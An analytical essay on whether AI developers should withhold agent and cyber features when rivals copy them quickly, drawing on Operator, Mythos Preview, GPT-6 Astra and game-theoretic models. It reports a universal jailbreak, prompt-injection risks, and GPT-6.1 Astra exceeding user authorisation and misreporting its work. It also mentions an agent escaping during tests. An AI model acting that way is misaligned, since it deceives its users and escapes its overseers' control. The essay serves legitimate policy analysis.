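The copies of deep research and Manus came after launches that had shown outsiders the features worked and people wanted them. Outsiders don't get that information about a feature that stays inside a laboratory, so the speed of those copies doesn't show how long a withheld feature would take to appear elsewhere.

A withheld feature also has no launch day from which to count a lag, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

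Programmers can still create an open-source version of an unlaunched feature, because they also build things that no company has sold. The open projects gpt-researcher, Agent S and OpenClaw all came out before the OpenAI products they resemble (deep research, Operator and Dots, respectively). The programmers could rent capable models and read published research, which was enough to start from.

These examples show that independent invention happens, but not how often. People remember the open projects that succeeded, and nobody has a list of the features that no outsider thought of building. A developer that keeps a feature quiet therefore can't rely on secrecy or assume that a copy would appear within days.

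### OpenAI's delay of Operator

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would launch Operator in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) covered that story and added an update on 7 January 2025 saying that, according to The Information, worries about prompt injection had delayed the product. OpenAI launched it on 23 January. The length of the delay is unclear, because Bloomberg's sources had already named January and nobody has published an earlier target date.

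Computer use was on the market throughout OpenAI's delay in releasing Operator. Anthropic's version came out 93 days before Operator, and the open model UI-TARS came out two days before it. Anthropic's version was aimed at developers, so OpenAI's delay kept a polished consumer product from people who couldn't program, but anyone who wanted to build with the ability, including an attacker, could already do so.

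Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards. He thought OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. His remark suggests that OpenAI had to consider its reputation as well as its users' safety, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

The delay also didn't remove the danger. In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes a security update to Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI shipped the update, which included a newly trained model, after finding a new class of injections through its own automated attacks. If OpenAI had held Operator back until it had a complete defence, it would still have been waiting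 eleven months later. A shorter delay could have given OpenAI time for only partial defences, such as Operator's screen monitor.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its closed rivals

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. It gave a group of companies access under the name Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own products and in widely used software, but it didn't put the model on general sale. Anthropic said it wanted defenders to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became broadly available. It estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability.

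It took at most 23 days for another model to roughly match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. On 30 April, Britain's AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. No model had finished it before Mythos Preview. The two also scored about the same on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a program or system to find hidden text. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*.

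The gap was larger on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn real flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to a post quoted in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. So OpenAI had matched some of what Anthropic withheld, but possibly not the most dangerous part.

GPT-5.5 wasn't a copy of Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have trained it in the three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so the work must have been well under way by then. When two laboratories are at about the same stage, the gap between their releases may only reflect different schedules, and neither knows the other's schedule well enough to predict the gap.

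The public still didn't get the full ability in April. About 40 organisations had Mythos Preview by early May. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone but trained it to refuse dangerous cyber requests, and reserved less restricted versions for vetted defenders. This approach depends on the refusals working. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got round the safeguards whatever the request. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem before launch, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version.

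Anthropic didn't have sole control over how long the restriction lasted. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged the company, on national security grounds, not to give more organisations access.

### Could open models already do the same work?

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE claimed that small open models could do much of what Mythos Preview had done. In tests described in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE isolated the code containing each of several flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked the models to assess it. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

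Only one of the eight models, gpt-oss-120B, identified the whole chain of errors behind a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Qwen3-32B classified the faulty code as robust.

A reader then found that one of the models still reported a flaw when given the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE repeated this check three times with each of six models. Only gpt-oss-120B recognised the repaired code as safe every time, and three of the others reported a flaw on every attempt. A program that called all code faulty would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test, so that score is weak evidence of how useful these models are for finding flaws.

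AISLE's models also had a much easier job than Mythos Preview, because they were given the right function and some explanation of how it worked, while Mythos Preview had to find the function in a large body of code. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critic of the AISLE study cites an experiment by Semgrep, another security company, in which even leading models failed to find these flaws when they had no hints and worked in the same environment as Mythos Preview.

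Building the attack was harder still. It needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time. Mythos Preview split the instructions across 15 separate requests. When AISLE described this obstacle to its models, none thought of that solution, though several suggested others that AISLE didn't test. Fort acknowledges that his experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, because AISLE sells a system that can run on many models. Some coverage left out his caveats, including The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

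A better harness can supply some of the missing help. Anthropic had outlined its own, which puts the model in an isolated environment, ranks files by how exposed they are to attack, lets the model form and test guesses, and checks the results. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports a similar approach using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both sold through APIs, in the free harness OpenCode. Vidoc claims to have reproduced or made meaningful progress on findings in software such as FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg. If so, part of what Anthropic withheld was already available to anyone who could write the harness and pay for the requests.

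The user's skill helps reconcile these results with Anthropic's claims. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) cites a person who had used Mythos Preview and said it found more from a weaker prompt, while older models needed longer and more detailed instructions. An expert with a good harness could get much of the same work from an older model, so the restriction did more to keep the ability from non-experts.

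Open models caught up with different parts of the ability at different times.

| Ability | Who else had it | Time after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a flaw in code that a person has picked out | Several small open models, unreliably | None, since these models were already public |
| Attacking a whole simulated network | GPT-5.5, with refusals for ordinary users | 23 days at most |
| Finding flaws in a targeted search | GLM-5.2, with open weights | 67 days |
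| Attacking a whole simulated network with an open model | Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind the best American models | Not yet matched by Kimi K3 |

Sivesind (2026) makes the claim about GLM-5.2 in *Alert*, citing tests by Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 out of 32 steps on AISI's simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

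Developers of open models can delay releases too. In August Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at attacking software. The company planned to test and strengthen its safeguards in the meantime. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security firms got access first. The delay was short compared with Anthropic's restriction, and Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws. The company admitted that it would have no control over how people used or changed the weights after release. It also can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so it can't withdraw a feature that turns out badly the way a closed developer can.

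### What defenders did with the head start

A head start helps only if people use it, as Mozilla did. IDM reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found while evaluating Mythos Preview.

A study described in the post that Mediafax quotes compared 13 American companies that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology companies that did not. The American companies each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, roughly 120% more on a base of 29. The gain was only about 40% in a comparison with 26 large companies from outside China. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, since large companies resemble each other more. Anthropic also chose the 13 companies, perhaps because they were well placed to benefit. The study measured how many flaws were disclosed, not whether they were repaired on every computer that had them.

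Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that a rush of serious disclosures in October 2026 was already being called "Black October". He saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in known flaws to continue for a long time. So six months after Anthropic's announcement, defenders had not finished the work that the head start was meant to give them time to do.

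### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept selling its models to the public but restricted what they would do. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out the policy in August, shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Approved defenders could apply for one of two levels of access to advanced cyber functions, so that defenders would have these functions before attackers used similar tools on a large scale. The version of Astra that went on general sale in September refuses advanced cyber requests. In November OpenAI added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for selected customers.

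Tests with the safeguards switched off show what the public version withholds. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported on 2 December that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in every run it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168.

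The network was easier to attack than a real target in some ways. No security staff were watching it, and a mistake in its set-up let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed under what were presumably the same conditions, so Astra could do something that OpenAI's earlier model could not.

Nobody had published a Zero Energy result for an open model by then. The nearest comparison is a test by the firm Vals, which WIRED reported and Mediafax summarised. Vals tested GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a different restricted OpenAI model, and an open DeepSeek model on two simulated company networks. OpenAI's model met about 81% of the goals, and DeepSeek's met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company and using it to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt with DeepSeek's model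 cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

Someone OpenAI refused could therefore download a model that did most of the same work on simpler networks. The wait for an open model as capable as Astra was probably longer. If open models stay six to seven months behind at hacking, one will match Astra in about March or April 2027, but that lag may change.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

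OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because the model had not met the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex to carry out more complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* (Mediafax), citing Reuters, says the model did not always stay within what the user had authorised or report accurately what it had done. In some tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI gave no new release date.

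OpenAI had restricted Astra's cyber functions because they were too effective when misused, but it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model worked badly for its users. Few customers want an agent that misreports its work, so there was less demand for a rival to meet. Customers also still had GPT-6 Astra, which could do many of the same jobs.

No one can say when something comparable to GPT-6.1 Astra appeared elsewhere. It never went on sale, so customers couldn't compare it with other products, and a rival model that finished the same tasks might not have had the same faults. AISI's December results include GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had a newer model ready for testing within about two months. Those results come from a hacking test, which can't show whether the newer model still had the problems with authorisation and honesty.

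### Where users went when Claude Fable 5 disappeared

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 offers a rare look at what users do when a leading model disappears, although its developer didn't choose to withhold it. On 12 June 2026 an American export order required Anthropic to stop serving foreign nationals. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's report, explains that Anthropic couldn't tell users' nationalities in real time, so it had to cut off everyone, including Americans. Businesses that relied on the model had no warning. The government lifted its restrictions within weeks.

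Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. According to Inside Retail's *How did Z.ai become China's latest disruptor?*, the model soon ranked above Anthropic's on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models. Some experts told the publication that the curbs on Anthropic and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2. One of them, Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI, thought programmers were learning that depending only on American models behind an API was risky.

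It is hard to tell how many people moved because of the order, since GLM-5.2 was new at the time, good at programming and cheap. Inside Retail says it costs about a sixth of what leading American models cost to run, while Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts it at roughly half. Users had also been moving to open models for months. Open models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026, and in June they held the top five places, with Claude Opus 4.7 sixth.

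OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing a name in their settings. Large American companies are slower to switch, and many avoid Chinese models because they worry about data security, especially in banking. The developers in Mozilla's survey, who add AI to their software, fall somewhere in between. Half used both open and closed models, and 21% used only closed ones, so about 70% of those who used closed models also used open ones (50 divided by 71). These developers could switch easily, but they might not all do so.

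The Fable 5 order probably led to more switching than a quiet decision not to launch a feature would, because people who had built their work around the model needed a replacement at once. Nobody depends on a feature that never launched, and most people wouldn't know what to look for.

### A worked illustration

The share of people who switch can matter more than the time a copy takes. The following numbers are made up to show why.

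Suppose a developer withholds a feature for W months, and a copy arrives after L months. A share s of the people who would have used the original switch to the copy. Each month of using the copy does h times as much harm as a month of using the original. If the developer had launched the feature, each user would have had W months of use. With the feature withheld, there is no use for the first L months, and afterwards a share s of the users have the copy for the remaining W − L months. The harm avoided per user, in months of using the original, is:

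harm avoided = W − h·s·(W − L)

With W = 12 and L = 4, withholding avoids 12 − 0.8 = 11.2 months of harm if one user in ten switches to a copy as harmful as the original (s = 0.1, h = 1). If eight in ten switch, it avoids 12 − 6.4 = 5.6 months. If eight in ten switch to a copy three times as harmful, the result is 12 − 19.2 = −7.2, so withholding does more harm than launching.

The table gives the same three cases with a copy that is available from the start and with one that takes eight months.

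| Share who switch (s) | Harm of the copy (h) | Copy from the start | Copy after 4 months | Copy after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 | 3 | −16.8 | −7.2 | 2.4 |

When few people switch, the lag hardly matters, because withholding avoids most of the harm even if a rival sells the same feature from the first day, as Anthropic did when OpenAI held back Operator. Each extra month of lag avoids h·s months of harm, which is 0.1 in the top row and 2.4 in the bottom row. Slowing copiers down is therefore most valuable when many people would switch to a dangerous alternative.

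Withholding backfires only if h·s is greater than W ÷ (W − L), which is 1.5 with a four-month lag. Since s can't be more than 1, the copy would have to be more than 1.5 times as harmful as the original. An open agent that runs with its sandbox off and full access to someone's email could be that harmful. But h can be below 1 if people switch to a rival product with better safeguards, or to a copy too weak to do much damage.

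### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all users alike, which makes it badly wrong for hacking. Suppose 1% of users would do all the harm, and all of them would switch, compared with only 10% of other users. About 11% of users would then switch overall, and the formula would give 11.1 months of harm avoided. The true figure would be four months, the length of the lag, because all the harmful users would switch. For a feature that mainly endangers its own users, such as an agent that might send an email to the wrong person, the behaviour of ordinary customers matters more, and it is reassuring if few users switch overall.

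A free copy may also attract people who would never have bought the original. If it gains one new user for every two that the original would have had, and h is 1, the new users' eight months of use add four months of harm per original user. On the other hand, the formula assumes that no copies appear if the developer launches the feature. Copies of deep research and Manus appeared because of the launches, so a launch can lead to harm from copies as well as from the original. Withholding the feature may also lengthen the lag, because a copier without a finished product to imitate might start much later than month four.

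The formula leaves out the benefits of the withheld feature. People who can't use the feature lose those benefits, which for a cyber model include finding flaws before criminals do. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to their restricted models instead of withholding them from everyone. The organisations without access, including many small software projects, bear most of the loss.

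Harm also changes from month to month. If defenders repair enough flaws in the four months before the copy arrives to halve the harm it does in every later month, the result for s = 0.8 and h = 1 rises from 5.6 to 8.8 months. Four more months of lag would add the same amount.

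## Does fast copying make restraint by one developer pointless?

Fast copying makes restraint pointless only if a rival's version soon reaches the same people and does at least as much harm, and if nobody makes use of the time before it arrives. The first condition often holds for software, but the other two are much less certain.

The argument against holding back runs like this:

1. If one developer withholds an autonomous feature, others will soon offer it.
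2. Their version will do at least as much harm as the withheld one would have done.
3. Holding back costs the developer money or influence.
4. So the developer should release the feature.

Anthropic's chief executive accepts a similar argument about AI as a whole, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers (Amodei, 2026). But he also calls on companies to slow down, so he evidently doesn't think the argument rules out all restraint.

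### Will others soon offer the feature?

The argument that restraint is pointless assumes that others would soon release the same feature anyway. Programmers have copied harnesses, the software around a model, in days, while open developers have taken months to match the models themselves, so the assumption is more plausible for harnesses. But most of the fast copies followed a launch and resulted from it, so they don't show that others would have built the feature if the developer had held it back.

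A launch may also create demand, because some people who had never thought of wanting an always-on agent see one demonstrated and look for a cheaper version. It is hard to say how many do, since the evidence is a few famous launches with no comparison cases. Programmers also sometimes build such agents without a launch to prompt them, as happened with OpenClaw.

A developer can be right that others are working on something and still misjudge how close they are. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought Germany was probably working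 on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Anthropic made the opposite mistake with Claude Mythos Preview. It expected rivals to need at least six months to match the model's hacking ability, but OpenAI roughly matched it within 23 days. A developer's guess about its rivals is therefore weak support for either decision.

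### Will people use the other version?

A copy can only do harm if people use it. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production less often than closed ones (51% against 63%), so people who try a free alternative are somewhat less likely to rely on it.

Closed models reach production more often than open ones mainly at large companies. According to Business Standard, small companies got open models into production 53% of the time and closed ones 54%. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, the rates were 57% and 73%. If the same pattern holds for agents, withholding a feature would leave more large companies without a working substitute, while small ones would manage almost as well with an open model.

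Support from a vendor makes a bigger difference. AI projects with help from an established vendor reached production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built entirely in-house. An open agent therefore becomes a closer substitute for a proprietary one when a company sells it with installation and support, as several Chinese companies did with OpenClaw.

Mozilla also reports that open models have about a third of usage but only 4% of revenue, which might suggest that few people depend on them. But the two figures seem to come from different periods. Business Standard pairs the 4% with a share of about one-fifth, measured between May and September 2025, and the Open Source Initiative also gives 20%. Closed models charged nearly six times as much per request, and this difference in price is enough to explain the low revenue:

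open models' share of revenue = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 6) = 4%

Usage of open models is therefore the better guide to how many people would switch, and it is high for agents. In June 2026, open models led OpenRouter by volume of text, although closed models handled more separate requests. Business Standard attributes the difference to coding assistants and other agents, which use a lot of text for each task. By August, according to Mozilla, an open developer led on requests too, as DeepSeek had overtaken Google, which had been first for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, but Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor have also used Chinese open models for work such as customer assistance and coding.

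These figures describe customers who could have used either kind of model and often chose the cheaper one. They don't measure what people do when a developer withholds a feature. Someone who couldn't get the closed version would have more reason to switch to an open one, provided they knew the feature existed.

### Would the other version do as much harm?

Copies often lack some of the original's safeguards, which supports the second premise. But the premise also requires a comparison with what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that an open model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do with closed models or older tools such as search engines.

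Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps, which also work for an agent. If the worry is that criminals will use a free deep research agent to write convincing scam emails, the first step is to describe that threat exactly, including who would do it and how. The second is to find out how much of this fraud already happens, and the third is to list the existing defences, such as spam filters. The fourth is to find evidence of what the agent adds, perhaps by measuring how much time it saves a scammer. The fifth is to assess how easily the defences could adapt, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not shown what open models added.

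The same test can justify releasing a closed feature. If a rival already sells an equally capable agent with weaker safeguards, one more launch may add little risk. But the developer needs evidence that the rival's agent is as capable and less safeguarded, and the existence of a copy is not enough. For example, AISLE's small models could explain a flaw that someone had already located, which is far less dangerous than finding the flaw and building the attack.

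Small additions can also mount up. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% easier than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they make the attack about 2.6 times as easy (1.1^10). A developer that compares its release only with the latest rival would miss this, but it can also compare the release with what was available at a fixed date in the past.

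### Can openness reduce harm?

Supporters of open models argue that wide access makes people safer. The Open Source Initiative lists as benefits being able to inspect and change a model, keep data private and control how the model runs. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, told CNN in *Open vs. closed* (2026) that companies can use open models to build cybersecurity defences for their own needs. Hugging Face had already relied on an open model after July's attack, when closed ones refused to help. Openness also protects users from losing access, as customers of Claude Fable 5 did for about 20 days in June.

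If these benefits are large enough, an open copy could do less harm overall than the closed original. The second premise would then be false, and the prospect of an open copy would be a poor reason for a developer to rush out its own version.

The main objection is that nobody can withdraw published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about control in general. It applies to repairs too, since many people will keep running an old download. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face. A hidden fault in one of them could therefore spread widely, but inspectors could also cover much of the use by checking those few models well.

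Whether an open copy does more good than harm probably depends on the feature. Defenders can use an open model to search their own code for flaws, but attackers can use the same model on someone else's code. It is harder to see how the public benefits from a harness whose only change is to leave out confirmations.

### What does holding back cost?

A developer that holds back may lose customers to a rival. In the second part of his essay, published that November, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always. Neither estimates the loss. A short delay should lose fewer customers than never launching, especially if they expect the feature to arrive.

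Restraint can also influence other developers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The account also comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it. Still, if one developer's restraint makes others more likely to hold back, that weakens the argument that restraint is pointless because others will release the feature anyway.

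Developers sometimes argue that they must stay in the lead to have any influence on how the industry behaves. Thezvi objects that a laboratory trying to set an example by leading also speeds up its rivals, and that it could set the same example from second place. A laboratory far behind the leaders would probably have less influence, but releasing a single feature a few months late would hardly put it that far behind.

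Even if all three premises were true, restraint would not be pointless if the delay itself were useful. Defenders gained something from early access to Mythos Preview even though OpenAI soon caught up. They would have gained much less if Anthropic had kept the model secret.

### When every developer decides alone

Suppose 20 developers could release the same feature, and most think it too dangerous. One optimist is enough to put it on the market. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of releasing the feature, then:

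chance that at least one releases it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing a feature, the chance that at least one does is 64%. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or reckless. Suppose each developer wants to release the feature only if it would do more good than harm, but each estimate contains a random error. The feature will be released if the developer with the most favourable error judges it beneficial, even if all the others hold it back. If the feature's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is already about 50%.

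Restraint by one developer can still matter even if the feature will probably appear whatever that developer does. If each of the other 19 developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing it, there is a 38% chance that none of them will (0.95^19). In that case, the cautious developer's decision determines whether the public gets the feature. Restraint would be pointless only if the chance of no other release were close to zero.

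Far more developers can write a harness than can train a model. If a thousand programmers each have a 0.1% chance of publishing a harness, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If only three laboratories can train a model of the required quality, and each has a 5% chance of releasing it, there is a 14% chance that at least one will.

Real developers also aren't independent, since they read the same research, hire from one another and watch what their rivals sell. If all 20 always reached the same judgement, the chance of a release would be 5%, the same as for one developer alone. Shared information therefore makes a lone mistake less likely, but when one developer is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too. Competition links their decisions as well, because one launch can persuade others to follow. The formula also leaves out who releases the feature, which matters for agents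 because one developer may add a sandbox and another may not.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each developer become more cautious as the number of possible releasers grows. A developer should consider that if it were the only one in favour, all the others would have judged the feature harmful, which is evidence against its own estimate of the feature's value. In one version of their model, a lone developer should release the feature on any estimate above zero. With two developers, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

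Developers could also share their evidence or let someone else decide. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias. They prefer to rely on existing laws and institutions, and give the example of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information useful in making biological weapons.

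*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without general consent often do good. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that history does not clearly support their advice. Among open agents, a rule that made everyone wait until all agreed would have stopped many useful projects too. The case for deferring to others is stronger when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as it is with published weights.

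### How rivals affect safety in a race

Pressure from competitors can also change how carefully a developer works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking more risk.

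All the teams mind losing to a rival equally, and the model calls this their enmity (e). An enmity of 0 means that a team doesn't care who succeeds, and an enmity of 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety alone. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses:

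safety = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2 and e = 1, teams choose full safety when there are two of them. When there are five, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, which carries a 60% risk of disaster. The table gives the risk for the same values of μ and e, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
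| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals and more information both make the race more dangerous here. But more rivals can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, if capability matters a great deal and enmity is moderate (μ = 4, e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. Halving it in the table's first row would lower the risk for five teams from 60% to 20%.

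When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a leader is less careful when a rival is close behind. Fast copying could therefore make a leader less careful by shortening its lead, and public benchmarks would make the problem worse by showing everyone how short the lead is.

This model fits agent features only loosely. It has one winner and leaves out what later finishers do, but several companies can sell similar agents for years, and an open copy can do harm long after the original appears. In the model, a leader also has no reason to cut corners because of a copier that is far behind. The model is more useful for thinking about OpenAI and Anthropic, which often release comparable AI models within weeks of each other, than about a programmer who has rebuilt a harness.

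### Rules that mention rivals

Developers have put versions of this reasoning into their own rules. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

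These conditions address much of what is wrong with the simple argument, because a competitor's launch alone does not release OpenAI from its rules. Their weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and it may have to do so while a rival is taking its customers.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the result of the racing model, in which a leader's caution depends on its lead. If other laboratories adopt the same rule, two that are level with each other could both continue without adequate safeguards because neither has a significant lead.

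Both policies concern the most capable models and the companies that train them. They would have little effect on a feature such as Cowork or Dots, where the new part is mostly software.

### Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown

Seven months later Amodei asked the industry to slow down together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

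Amodei, who was not asking for a halt, argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second and third steps need other participants, and evaluators can make these steps easier to arrange by letting each company see that its rivals are keeping their promises.

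The replies from other companies were supportive but contained few commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies would then be doing jointly what OpenAI and Anthropic have done separately. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but not the danger from agents that escape during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July.

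Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and on distillation. Others suspected a commercial motive, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Going public could also discourage a slowdown, though, since investors may like a responsible image but also want fast growth.

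Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel. In November he followed the essay with legislative proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the risks depend heavily on how they build it. Thezvi accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for much more capable ones.

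### Would an agreement bind open projects?

Amodei's second step would cover leading companies in democratic countries, which could include an open-weight developer such as Mistral. It would not cover Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, whose open models have been among the strongest. It also could not cover every programmer who might publish a harness. But those programmers usually rent a model, so an agreement about which models to sell would limit what their harnesses could do.

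If the leading laboratories together stopped advancing for a year while open developers kept up their recent pace, open models would match theirs at hacking after about four to seven months. For the rest of the year, the most capable models might be ones anyone could download. Open developers would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much, because they would have no newer models to learn from or distil.

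An agreement that needs everyone's participation also reverses the unilateralist's curse, because any one member can spoil it. If six laboratories each had a 90% chance of keeping their promise, independently of the others, the chance that all six would keep it is only 53%. Some agreements can survive a defection, for instance if the remaining members still control most of the computing power.

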